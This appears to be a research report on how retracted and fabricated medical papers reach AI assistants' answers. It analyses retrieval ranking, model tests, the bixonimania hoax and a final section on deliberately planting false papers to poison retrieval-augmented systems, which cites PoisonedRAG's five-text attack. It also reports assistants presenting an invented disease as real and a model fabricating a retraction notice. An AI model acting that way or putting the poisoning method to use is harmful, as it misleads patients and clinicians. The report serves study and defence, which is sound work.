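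This is good evidence that OpenEvidence rarely invents references. But retracted papers and paper-mill articles are real publications, so they would not count as fabricated. Lotan and colleagues also did not assess whether the references supported the claims OpenEvidence cited them for.

The abstract doesn't report how many of the references were retracted. Journals retract two or three biomedical papers per thousand, so a random sample of 4,979 would contain about 10 to 15 retracted papers. The real number could be lower if OpenEvidence filters out retracted papers or cites many recent papers, which journals have had little time to retract. It could be higher if the tool tends to cite influential papers that later turned out to be wrong. Anyone with the list of references could count the retracted ones by checking it against the Retraction Watch Database.

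Research on the references AI tools give has focused on whether they exist, because early chatbots often made them up. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (2026), which includes OpenEvidence, is typical. Its five research questions cover whether the citations are real and relevant, how soon repeating a prompt produces duplicate or invented citations, whether different users get the same citations, and how the results compare with PubMed's. None covers whether a cited paper has been retracted or whether its journal is sound.

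Tay checked 100 references in 2026 and concluded that academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. The remaining errors included real papers that did not support the claim. A retracted paper would pass the same verification. Weikuan Gu told MIT Technology Review that a chatbot citing a retracted paper is "using a real paper, real material, to tell you something", which makes the mistake harder to notice.

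### How far the results apply to newer models

All the comparisons of several tools on retracted papers were done in 2025, with models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5, o3, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.5, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Most researchers used free versions, and paying customers may have had better search. The percentages therefore describe how assistants behaved in 2025 and are not estimates of how often today's assistants fail.

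McIntosh and Agrawal published the most recent evidence, two queries to ChatGPT, in October 2026. Besides the question about TIGIT, they asked whether there was any trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. ChatGPT offered a study by Brian Wansink, a former food researcher at Cornell University, as the closest match and called it peer-reviewed. It did not mention that the study had been retracted in April 2017.

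Both queries explicitly asked for trustworthy research, which gave the assistant more reason to include a warning than most queries would. The Wansink retraction was also old enough that a delay in updating databases probably doesn't explain the missing warning. But two queries are too few to estimate how often this happens. McIntosh and Agrawal do not report which model answered or how many other questions they tried, and people are more likely to publish striking failures than ordinary successes.

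The assistants show some signs of improvement. ChatGPT 5 got two more articles fully right than ChatGPT 4 did, though the difference could easily be luck. The number of retracted papers that Consensus cited fell from 18 to five in two months. That drop came from better data about retractions rather than a more capable language model, so progress in models alone may not fix the problem.

### Paper-mill and predatory articles in answers

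The tests described above used retracted papers because anyone can verify a retraction. A researcher picks a paper from a public list, asks the assistant a question and checks whether the answer mentions the retraction. Most paper-mill articles have not been retracted, so an assistant that presents one as ordinary research is describing it the same way the journal and the databases do.

The closest evidence comes from *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea, 2025), in which ChatGPT 4o-mini assessed 217 papers that were retracted or otherwise of concern. Some had not been retracted, but commenters had flagged them on PubPeer or elsewhere. None of the model's 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or concerns. Because the model was given each paper to judge, the test cannot show how often such papers turn up in answers to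 medical questions.

A researcher could collect the references from a few hundred of an assistant's answers and run them through a screening tool like the one Scancar and colleagues built for cancer papers. But given that tool's error rates, perhaps 30% to 60% of its flags would be wrong. The researcher could report how many references resemble mill papers, but not how many are fake, and could not fairly blame the assistant for citing any particular one.

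In the same screening data, the tool flagged 22% of papers on gastric cancer. If an assistant chose ten of the screened papers at random to answer a question, about two would be flagged on average, and the chance of at least one would be 92%. These figures give only a rough idea of the possible exposure, because assistants do not choose papers at random and the screening left out reviews and clinical trials, which assistants probably favour for questions about treatment.

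The tool also flagged many papers in high-impact journals, so a preference for prestigious journals would help less than one might expect. For the same reason, the high-impact references that Lotan and colleagues found in OpenEvidence's answers are only weak evidence that few of them came from paper mills.

They are better evidence that OpenEvidence seldom cites predatory journals, which rarely have a genuine high impact factor. Assistants that search broad catalogues such as OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar have more opportunity to cite them. Any measurement of how often these assistants do so would depend on whose list of predatory journals the researcher used.

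The tests also missed indirect contamination. If an assistant cites a review that pooled retracted trials, every test described here would count the answer as clean, because the assistant has not cited a retracted paper. An assistant can also repeat a retracted finding without citing any source. To detect either problem, researchers would have to trace the claim back through reviews and guidelines to the original trials. Much of that tracing has already been done for the meta-analyses in the VITALITY study, so researchers could ask assistants about the treatments whose results changed and see which version they give.

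## Why do neither the search step nor the model screen them out?

Search systems rank passages by how well they match a question, and the usual ranking formulas don't measure whether a paper is sound. The language model that processes the top passages rarely identifies retracted papers from its training, and it tends to treat what the passages report as true. It does much better when the text comes with a warning or when sound evidence outweighs the bad.

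### What a ranking score measures

Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, built search systems over several collections, including 16.2 million PubMed abstracts. One of their ranking methods was the keyword formula BM25, which adds up a contribution from each word in the question. With their settings, the contribution of one word is:

contribution = rarity × 1.9 × f / [f + 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4 × length / average length)]

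Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the abstract. In an abstract of average length, a word that occurs once contributes exactly its rarity value, and a word that occurs three times contributes about 1.5 times that value. Each further occurrence adds less, and the total never exceeds 1.9 times the rarity value.

A word's rarity is roughly the natural logarithm of the ratio of all abstracts to those that contain the word. A gene name that occurs in 500 of the 16.2 million abstracts has a rarity of about 10.4, compared with about 1.4 for a common word that occurs in 4 million. A question about an obscure gene will therefore bring up almost any abstract that names the gene, whoever wrote it.

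The researchers also gave title words double weight, as many search systems do in some form. This raises the score of any paper with the gene's name in its title, including one from a paper mill. The label "RETRACTED:" in a title has almost no effect on the score unless the question contains that word, because it only makes the record slightly longer.

Embedding search compares meanings instead of words, but it doesn't screen out these publications either. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used MedCPT, a pair of neural networks that turn questions and articles into vectors. Its developers trained it on records of PubMed searches, so it learned which articles go with which queries. A fabricated trial of a drug and a real one describe the same drug, disease and outcomes in similar language, so their vectors will probably be close together.

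Combining keyword and embedding search adds no information about quality either. A common method gives each document a score of 1/(60 + rank) from each list and adds the two scores. An abstract that ranks first by keywords and fifth by embedding gets 1/61 + 1/65, or about 0.032, whether or not it has been retracted.

Rerankers, which reorder the initial search results, also rank by relevance. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) compared several on 1,656 queries about *Dictyostelium*, a soil amoeba. The measure was mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the right passage comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. BM25 alone averaged 0.593. The best reranker raised the average by 0.114, while a small general-purpose one lowered it. A system can get the full score with a passage from a retracted paper, so tuning a ranker to do well on this measure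 does not protect against retracted papers.

### Where citation counts and journal prestige enter

A developer can add a measure of quality after computing similarity. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simple version:

score = similarity × source weight

They chose the weights by judgement, including 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government sources, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The system first collected three times as many documents as it needed so that it could reorder them using the weights.

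Their test was small, with ten questions and 120 health documents, ten of which made false or misleading claims. With the weights, misleading documents took up an average of 28% of the top five places, compared with 32% without them. The share fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two.

Weights of this kind would do even less to screen out the papers discussed here. Software that checks only the type of source treats retracted papers, mill papers and articles in predatory journals as peer-reviewed work. Suppose a retracted trial has a similarity of 0.80 to a question, and a government page that contradicts it has a similarity of 0.82. After weighting, the trial scores 0.76 and the government page about 0.74, so the trial ranks higher.

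The formula can also include citation counts or journal prestige at the same point, as another factor or an added bonus. Companies seldom publish their formulas, so it is hard to know how much either matters in a particular assistant. Both would probably lower the ranking of some predatory journals, but neither is a reliable way to identify retracted or paper-mill articles. A retracted paper keeps its earlier citations and, as Gracia found, often gains more.

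Mills can also raise both measures. According to *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, they often cite their own products, possibly as a service to customers who pay for citations. The same study cites an investigation of one mill whose prices could be directly linked to a journal's impact factor, which gives a mill a reason to target high-impact journals.

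Some researchers have tried to judge each piece of evidence individually. *META-RAG* (2025) describes a system that analyses the reliability of medical evidence, how far the studies differ, and whether the results apply to the case in question, then reorders and filters the evidence before passing it to a language model. This goes well beyond ranking by similarity, but a reliability check based only on the paper can rate a fabricated trial as reliable if the paper describes an excellent method.

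### The chance of retrieving a bad paper

Suppose a share p of the papers relevant to a question are unreliable, and the search returns k of them without regard to reliability. The chance that any one paper is sound is 1 − p. If the papers are independent draws, the chance that all k are sound is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so:

chance of at least one unreliable paper = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Share of relevant papers that are unreliable | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 30 |
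|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (about the yearly retraction rate) | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| 3% (an earlier estimate for mill papers in biology and medicine) | 14% | 26% | 60% |
| 10% (about the share flagged in cancer research) | 41% | 65% | 96% |

Tools that use more papers are more likely to include a bad one, although they also include more good ones to set against it. Nourbakhsh and colleagues passed five documents to the model, while OpenEvidence's answers in one study cited about 33 papers each.

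The bottom row probably overstates the risk, because some of the flagged cancer papers are genuine. With the corrected share of about 7%, the risk for ten papers falls from 65% to 52%. Several of the top passages may also come from the same paper. If ten passages come from six papers, k is 6.

The formula gives only the chance that a bad paper reaches the model. The chance of a wrong answer also depends on what else the search finds and how the model uses the results.

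### Why the risk is uneven

Unreliable papers are spread unevenly across medicine. Suppose they make up 1% of a literature that covers 20 equally large topics. If every topic had the same share, a search that returns ten papers would include at least one unreliable paper about 10% of the time. If all the unreliable papers were in one topic, they would make up 20% of it, and a ten-paper search on that topic would include at least one 89% of the time. Searches on the other 19 topics would return none.

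Averaged over all 20 topics, the risk in the second case is about 4%, less than half the risk in the first. An evaluation based on general medical questions could therefore show a low risk and miss the one topic where nearly every answer draws on bad papers.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes scoring AI research systems as 1 minus the share of their supporting citations that go to retracted papers without a warning. A system that cites 30 papers, one of them retracted, scores 0.97. According to the paper, most systems would score well on most questions, so the score is informative only on contested or fraud-prone subjects, where retracted papers and papers under an expression of concern are concentrated.

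Research on single genes in cancer is one such subject. *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations* describes a 2017 study by Jennifer Byrne and Cyril Labbé, who found strikingly similar papers on the effect of switching off one human gene in cancer cells. Such experiments need a control, a piece of genetic material that should not affect any human gene. Many of the papers used the same wrong control, which probably targeted a human gene. The retraction notice for one paper stated that its authors had outsourced the experiments to a biotechnology company.

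*Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences* reports that such papers also shared text, figure layouts and incorrect reagents, even when they were about different genes. A paper mill's template would produce these similarities, although honest laboratories can also copy a faulty reagent from an earlier paper.

There are thousands of human genes and many types of cancer, so there may be only a few papers on a particular gene in a particular cancer. If a paper mill produced four of the 12 papers on one gene in stomach cancer, a search that returns ten of the 12 will give the model at least two mill papers. Better ranking by relevance would not change that, because all 12 papers are about exactly what the user asked.

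### What models remember about retractions

A model could still screen out a retracted paper if it had learned of the retraction in training. Thelwall gave three open models, without web access, the title and abstract of each of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online, and asked whether the paper had been retracted. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

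OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B identified 29 of the papers as retracted (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B identified 25 (16%), and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19 (12%). Each model described the rest as not retracted. Combining the models would not help much, because all three missed the same 125 papers.

The models had learned about some retractions. All three identified the same 14 retracted papers, whereas fewer than one shared paper would be expected if their answers were unrelated. But when a model answered that a paper had not been retracted, it often gave the reason that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction. It seems to have relied on the text it was given instead of what it had learned.

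Thelwall suggests that models may not retain most retractions, or may store them in a way that a title and abstract do not bring back. The training data could contribute to this, since the peS2o dataset contained no warning about most of the retracted papers that Gracia checked in it. Such data would include the finding, perhaps repeated many times in other papers, but not the retraction.

False alarms were rare. When Thelwall asked the same question about 34,070 papers, nearly all of them unretracted, the models wrongly called a paper retracted 55 times with the full text and 28 times with only the title and abstract. That is at most about one in a thousand usable answers, though nearly half the full-text responses were missing or in the wrong format. The low rate is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always answered "no" would have raised no false alarms.

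When the models did describe a paper as retracted, the details they gave were often wrong. For one sound paper, a model made up a complete retraction notice that named the wrong journal and falsely alleged plagiarism of text, equations and figures. A user who asked for evidence might find such a notice more convincing than a plain "yes".

Metze and colleagues asked 21 chatbots to pick out the retracted papers in a list of 132, and the chatbots raised far more false alarms. Based on averages reported by Retraction Watch, at least about 30% of the papers they flagged had not been retracted. Random flagging would have been wrong about 60% of the time, so the chatbots did better than chance, but not well enough to rely on.

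The difference between the two studies probably comes partly from the questions they used. Metze and colleagues asked which papers in a list had been retracted, which suggests that some had. Many of the papers were also by Joachim Boldt, whose name is closely associated with retractions. Thelwall asked about one paper at a time and left out the authors' names.

### Whether models use what they remember

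An ordinary user does not ask whether each paper has been retracted, so a model would have to mention the retraction unprompted. ChatGPT 4o-mini never did when Thelwall and colleagues had it assess 217 retracted or questionable papers in September 2024. As in the later study, the model saw only titles and abstracts. It rated each paper's quality 30 times on a British scale of one to four stars.

The model gave 73% of the papers an average rating between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading"). The age of its training data does not explain these high ratings, since serious concerns about only eight of the 217 papers first arose after that data ended. The model may have marked down some papers because they were retracted, as 27 had unusually low ratings, but the reasons it gave were generally weak methods or a lack of novelty, and never the retraction.

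The researchers then took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly positive, and the model called the claim false in only 1%. It endorsed 12 of the claims all ten times. One concerned a species of cheetah, supposedly the earliest known, that scientists had named from a forged fossil. The journal had retracted the paper on that species in 2012.

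Some of the positive answers may have been right. The researchers left out papers retracted only for duplication or ethical breaches, but they did not ask the model about claims from sound papers for comparison. The two-thirds figure therefore cannot show whether the model gave positive answers about retracted claims as often as it would about other claims.

Debora Weber-Wulff, a computer scientist in Berlin, questioned the study's method. According to Horizons' *AI doesn’t recognise when an article has been retracted*, she blamed journals and universities for marking retractions so poorly that people struggle to find them too. This criticism is fair for the literature in general but weaker for this sample, because the researchers chose famous cases and found retraction notices for most of them.

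The model's answers were more cautious about well-known health controversies. They consistently expressed doubt about five of the 61 claims, three of which were about COVID-19. A model may learn more from public arguments about a claim than from a retraction notice. If so, it would be least likely to screen out obscure retracted papers.

### Whether models notice warnings and errors in the text

Two unplanned results in these studies suggest that models respond to a warning when it is in the text they are given. Two of the abstracts that Thelwall and colleagues first submitted turned out to be retraction notices, and ChatGPT gave them average ratings of 1.01 and 1.13 stars, close to the minimum. The large set of papers in Thelwall's later study included three with "RETRACTED:" in the title. When given the full text, the three models recognised these in eight of nine attempts.

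Gracia tested the effect of labels more systematically, using 59 errors that the European Union had corrected in its laws. Given the original and corrected versions of a passage side by side, five models had to choose the one that applied. Without labels, they chose the correct version 53% of the time, barely better than chance, and naming the law did not help. The four larger models mostly chose whichever version came second.

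When each passage had a date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, the four larger models were right 99% to 100% of the time. The smallest, Mistral 7B, was right 65% of the time. A capable model can therefore use a correction if the prompt includes it. The legal test was easier than most medical cases because the label pointed to the right answer. A retraction removes a finding without supplying a correct one, and the passage that reaches a medical assistant may have lost its label when software split up the paper.

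Without a label, a model would have to detect the problem from the paper itself. Thelwall asked the three models whether papers in eight journals contained clear errors of method. Depending on the model and journal, the answer was "yes" for 58% to almost 100% of the papers that received a usable answer. Gemma 3 reported clear errors in at least 97% of papers in every journal. A brief manual check of 30 papers found plausible serious problems in only two. Some of the supposed errors were not errors, and some were trivial.

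A warning that applies to nearly every paper cannot separate bad papers from good ones. Specialised classifiers can be better at recognising the style of paper mills. But a paper with believable invented numbers may contain no visible error, so a human reviewer could miss it too.

### What models do with misleading evidence

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a misleading document changes a model's answer. It used 22 questions about COVID-19 and 27 about other health topics, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Human assessors had already judged web pages and news articles on each question as helpful or harmful, based largely on whether the documents agreed with the medical evidence.

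The researchers added documents that a language model had written to mislead. Some reversed the facts in a helpful document, and others, called "Liar" documents, were written from scratch to support the wrong answer. The researchers skipped the search step and gave each model one document with the question. The table shows how often two of the six models answered correctly when the question was worded neutrally.

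| Document supplied | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 82% | 86% | 86% |
| Helpful | 98% | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful, written by people | 38% | 43% | 70% | 80% |
| Helpful document with facts reversed | 35% | 37% | 79% | 83% |
| "Liar" document | 4% | 3% | 19% | 31% |

GPT-4.1 answered 89% of general health questions correctly by itself, but only 38% when given one harmful page that contradicted the right answer. Both models were less affected on COVID-19 questions, perhaps because their training had included more about false claims on that subject. The other four models showed broadly the same pattern.

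The harmful pages that people wrote are the closest match to unintentional contamination, since nobody designed them to fool a language model, but they are not scientific papers. A retracted trial might be more persuasive than they are because it has a methods section and precise numbers, or less persuasive because it states its conclusions more cautiously.

The user's wording also mattered. Given a harmful page, GPT-4.1 was right 51% of the time when the question leaned towards the correct answer and 33% when it leaned towards the wrong one. A patient who has heard a false claim and asks how the treatment works is therefore at greater risk of a wrong answer than one who asks whether it works.

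### How good evidence protects the answer

On general health questions that leaned towards the correct answer, GPT-4.1 was right only 1.7% of the time when given a "Liar" document alone. Adding a helpful document raised this to 39% if the helpful document came first and 45% if it came second. The order made little difference, and the model was still right less than half the time.

The balance of evidence had a larger effect. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 ten passages, eight of one kind and two of the other. When eight were helpful, its accuracy was nearly always close to 100% and often reached it. When eight came from "Liar" documents, it answered only about 4% of the general health questions correctly, even with wording that favoured the correct answer. Each percentage is based on at most 27 questions, so small differences mean little, but this difference is very large.

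These results make the 65% in the exposure table less alarming. If 10% of relevant papers are unreliable, a search that returns ten papers will include one unreliable paper on average. The other nine will often outweigh it if they address the same point and contradict it, which is reasonable to hope for when the question is common and the drug is widely studied.

There is much less reason to hope that the model will screen out bad papers about an obscure gene in one type of cancer. Several of the available papers may come from mills, and the genuine ones may not have tested the same claim. Laboratories have little reason to repeat a minor finding, so there may be no published result that contradicts it. The model then has no good evidence to weigh against the bad, and it probably learned little about such a narrow subject in training.

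The search step can also make an imbalance in the collection worse. In another test, Amirshahi and colleagues pooled all the documents and had a standard reranker choose the ten most relevant passages. For general health, the misleading AI-written documents made up about 77% of the collection but 94% of the chosen passages. GPT-4.1 answered only 13% of the neutral questions correctly. The collection was deliberately extreme, with six misleading versions for every helpful document.

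Nourbakhsh and colleagues found, by contrast, that retrieved text often changes a model's accuracy very little. On three sets of multiple-choice medical questions, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 86.4% without search, 86.9% with PubMed abstracts and 86.5% with posts from Yahoo Answers, a public question-and-answer site. Medical textbooks lowered the average to 83.6%.

The two studies are compatible because Amirshahi and colleagues supplied documents that gave a clear answer to the question, while an ordinary search often returns text that does not settle it, and the model can then fall back on what it learned in training. The near-equal scores for PubMed and Yahoo Answers show that average accuracy on such tests is a poor measure of corpus quality, since a developer could fill the corpus with much worse sources and see hardly any change in the score.

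### Which results may have changed

Most of these experiments used models that newer ones have since outperformed. The ChatGPT 4o-mini results date from 2024, Metze and colleagues questioned their chatbots in April and July 2025, and Amirshahi and colleagues could include GPT-5 only in their single-document test. Thelwall's study appeared in 2026 but used open models from 2025. None of the experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, which may recognize more retracted papers from their training and be misled less often by the documents they are given.

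Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.1 gives a limited idea of the trend. When given a harmful page, GPT-5 was right more often, by six percentage points on general health questions and ten on COVID-19 questions, but "Liar" documents misled it almost every time on general health.

Gracia's label test, from October 2026, is the most recent and most encouraging of the model experiments, but the larger models succeeded because the prompt identified which version was the correction. Better training cannot fully replace that information, because journals will retract some papers after a model's training has ended. For those papers, the assistant has to get the retraction status from a source outside the model when it answers.

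## What does this contamination show about planting false papers on purpose?

Retracted and fabricated papers enter medical databases, stay there for years and reach users through AI answers, although nobody meant them to mislead an AI system. This partly supports the idea that anyone could plant a false medical claim on purpose. There is strong evidence that a false paper can easily get published and survive, but much weaker evidence that it could change an answer about a well-studied treatment.

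Deliberate planting has four conditions. A source that the assistant searches has to accept the false document, and the document has to stay there until somebody asks a relevant question. The search then has to retrieve it, and the model has to believe it, in the sense of repeating its claim as fact. The attempt fails if any one of these steps fails, so the chances multiply:

chance of success = P(accepted) × P(stays) × P(retrieved) × P(believed)

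Each factor is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones have. With invented values of 50%, 90%, 40% and 50%, a single paper would succeed 9% of the time, and ten independent papers would have a 61% chance of at least one success. Papers making the same claim would not be fully independent, but a low success rate per paper is still poor protection against somebody who can publish many.

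### An invented disease

The closest thing to a real-world test of all four conditions is an experiment by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team. They invented "bixonimania", a pink discolouration of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Chris Stokel-Walker reported the experiment in *Nature* in April 2026. In a May 2026 interview in Scientific American, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said she wanted to show her students how information from the web ends up in language models.

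The team published two blog posts and two preprints in early 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), went online on 26 April, 11 days after submission. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), which described a supposed randomised trial, went online on 6 May, two days after submission.

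Both preprints contained plain warning signs. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and the author's university does not exist. The first preprint reports that a diagnostic program was 92% accurate and adds that "this entire paper is made up". The second calls its participants "made-up individuals" and gives them skin types such as Q and Z, although dermatologists use a scale of six numbered types. The funders include the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, and the first preprint thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory on the USS Enterprise.

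Most of these clues are far from the abstract. In the first preprint, the admission is in the results section and the joke funders are near the end. The abstract looks ordinary, except that it gives blue light a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is the range for green to red light. A system that retrieved only the abstract would have given the model almost no sign of the hoax.

AI assistants soon described bixonimania as a real disease. In April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine, citing *Nature*, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. The search engine Perplexity stated that the disease might affect one person in 90,000, according to the Argentine newspaper La Nación (2026).

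Perplexity's answer is the best evidence that a preprint reached a model, because the first preprint's abstract gives the same figure. Some of the April answers may have drawn on the blog posts alone, since the first preprint was online for only the last five days of that month and the second wasn't online at all. Answers that appeared this quickly more likely came from live web searches than from training data, because developers take months to train and release a model. Osmanovic Thunström, however, explains the result mainly through training data, especially Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

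The experiment was a demonstration, and the published accounts omit much of what a careful test would need. Some of the questions named bixonimania, which encourages a chatbot to accept that the disease is real. Neither the interview nor the Smithsonian article reports the share of answers that repeated the hoax, or mentions a comparison with an invented disease that nobody had written about.

Chatbots suggested bixonimania less readily when asked only about symptoms. Osmanovic Thunström recalls that they first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and named bixonimania only after she had ruled out the likelier causes and mentioned long hours in front of a screen.

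### How the disease reached a journal

In November 2024, the invented disease appeared in a peer-reviewed article about dark circles under the eyes, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024). The researchers examined 250 patients at an Indian hospital and found that those with more severe discolouration spent more time looking at screens. In discussing this result, they described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light, adding the false claim to an argument they were already making.

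Osmanovic Thunström believes that this citation made chatbots treat the disease as more credible. That is plausible, but she gives no measurements from before and after the citation.

The article appeared in *Cureus*, which later published the review with 25 untraceable studies. *Cureus* retracted the article in March 2026, after *Nature* contacted the journal. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* quotes the reason given in the notice as "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* on 10 April 2026 because of its fabricated content and has also taken down the other preprint.

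Around this time, ChatGPT described bixonimania to *Nature* as probably "a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later it described the disease as real. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at providing accurate medical information. Several AI systems gave corrected answers after *Nature* published its report. By then, a search could find many articles about the hoax as easily as the preprints. A planted claim that nobody had exposed would have no such articles to counter it.

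### Acceptance and persistence

Accidental contamination is good evidence that a false paper can get published, since mill papers have appeared even in journals from the largest publishers. The bixonimania preprints show that a preprint server may even post a paper that openly describes itself as invented.

Journals also miss false material inside otherwise ordinary papers. An audit of open-access papers in PubMed Central, described in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), flagged thousands of suspected fabricated references. In one paper on urinary-diversion surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Reviewers who do not check whether a reference exists are unlikely to notice when a real reference points to a hoax paper.

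None of this shows how likely a new attempt is to succeed, because researchers can count the bad papers that journals published but not the ones that editors turned away. Mill papers also tend to make minor claims that few specialists care about. A paper reporting that a common heart drug kills patients would face much closer scrutiny. Retraction Watch's *Researcher claims his case report was stolen by someone else* reports that Web of Science removed *Cureus* from its index over concerns about article quality, so that journal may be an unusually easy target.

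There is stronger evidence that false papers stay available. Journals often leave papers up after they have been exposed, including nearly all of those that name the Pharmakon network, which sells authorship. The bogus bixonimania trial stayed online for 23 months, and the server withdrew it only after a journalist investigated. Even a prompt retraction would not remove the copies in fixed datasets or on users' computers.

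An attacker's false claim about a newly approved drug could influence decisions within weeks, well before most journals would finish an investigation.

The false papers that stay in the literature longest may be those that few people read. If a planted paper began to change medical advice, specialists would have a reason to examine it, but how soon they did so would depend on whether anyone traced the advice back to the paper.

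### Retrieval and belief

The accidental cases mainly show that ordinary relevance scores do not keep false papers out of search results. They do not show that a new false paper would outrank the existing literature, because many of the retracted papers that researchers used to test assistants were famous and had been cited for years. Some assistants hardly used the obscure retracted paper that Aaron Tay tried.

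A false paper about aspirin would have to compete with thousands of real ones. The bixonimania team avoided this competition by inventing a word. A search for that word could find only what the team had written and any text that repeated it. In BM25, a word that occurs in two of 16.2 million abstracts has a rarity value of about 15.9, compared with 10.4 for a gene name that occurs in 500.

A model usually answers correctly when sound passages clearly outnumber false ones. There were no sound passages about bixonimania, because no doctor had reason to write that it was not a disease. The experiment therefore shows that assistants can repeat a false claim as fact when no source contradicts it. It provides little evidence about whether one or two papers could reverse an answer that many trials support.

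Many real medical questions fall between these extremes. Rare diseases, newly approved drugs and single genes in particular cancers all have small literatures, and accidental contamination is already heavy in some of them. Users are also least likely to notice a wrong answer on these subjects.

### Clinics that write for search engines

Some misleading material is published to sell treatments, rather than by accident or as an attack. Jeremy Snyder and colleagues at Simon Fraser University in Canada asked six chatbots about stem cells as a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. The university's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that 540 queries produced 5,025 links to sources. Of these, 23.4%, or nearly 1,200, led to businesses that sell treatments.

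| Chatbot | Share of links that led to for-profit medical providers |
|---|---|
| Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

Research institutions supplied about half of the links, and governments and other public institutions supplied 3.7%. The researchers ran the queries for London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto.

The clinics wrote their pages to win customers, so this contamination is not unintentional in the way an honest but mistaken trial is. Many of the stem-cell businesses made unsupported claims about what they could treat, according to Snyder. But nothing in the university's account suggests that most of them were trying to influence a language model. Businesses have long written pages to rank well in search engines, and a chatbot that searches the web retrieves those pages.

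Some of the clinics may have come closer to deliberate planting. About 17% of the for-profit links, or roughly 200, led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that is unrelated to stem cells and that the researchers had not asked about. The researchers believe these clinics created pages about stem cells purely to appear in related searches. That is a reasonable guess, though a clinic might also write such a page to answer a question that parents often ask.

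The study counted links, and a link does not prove that the chatbot repeated the clinic's claims. Answers can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to clinics. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a separate test of five chatbots in which half the answers were problematic. Snyder's results are better evidence about retrieval, because they show that commercial pages can make up a large share of the sources in a field where real research exists, which the bixonimania experiment could not show.

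The same clinic pages were on the web for all six chatbots, so the gap between 53% and 0.8% must come largely from how each product searches and chooses its sources. An attack that worked on one assistant might therefore fail on another.

Clinics can make themselves look scientific in print as well as online. McGill University's *The Parallel World of Fakery* describes imitation institutions, including predatory journals, sham professional associations and official-sounding medical boards. A company that published a favourable but worthless study in a predatory journal would be trying to persuade patients and perhaps regulators. If an AI assistant then cited the study, the effect on the user would be the same as if the company had planted it for assistants to cite.

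### What laboratory attacks add

Computer scientists who tested targeted poisoning found that an attacker needs very few passages. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) added five false texts for each targeted general-knowledge question to collections of millions of documents, and the systems then gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested medical question answering with 225 combinations of collection, search method, question and planted content, and found the search step vulnerable to planted documents.

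Five planted texts can affect an answer even in a collection of millions, because the model receives only the few passages that the search returns. If the system passes five passages to the model, five closely matching planted texts could fill every place, however many sound documents rank below them.

These experiments skip what might be the hard part of a real attack, getting false texts into the collection and keeping them there. The researchers added the texts directly. In a real attempt, the text would have to pass as a scientific paper, and an editor or reviewer might change or reject it. The developer's software would then split it into passages in a way the attacker could not control.

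Some tests, including one by Amirshahi and colleagues, also used collections with far more misleading text than any real database would contain. Such tests show how a model behaves when bad evidence dominates, but not how often an attacker could cause this in PubMed.

### Why accidental rates are not a minimum

Accidental contamination does not give a firm lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, nor do laboratory results give a firm upper limit, because the cases differ in several ways at once.

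| | Retracted and mill papers | Bixonimania | Clinic web pages | Laboratory attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's aim | Publication, usually | To test AI systems | To attract customers | A chosen wrong answer |
| Check before entry | Journal review, often weak | Basic preprint screening | None | None |
| Competing sound evidence | Often plentiful | None | Some | Varies |
| Tested on public assistants | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |

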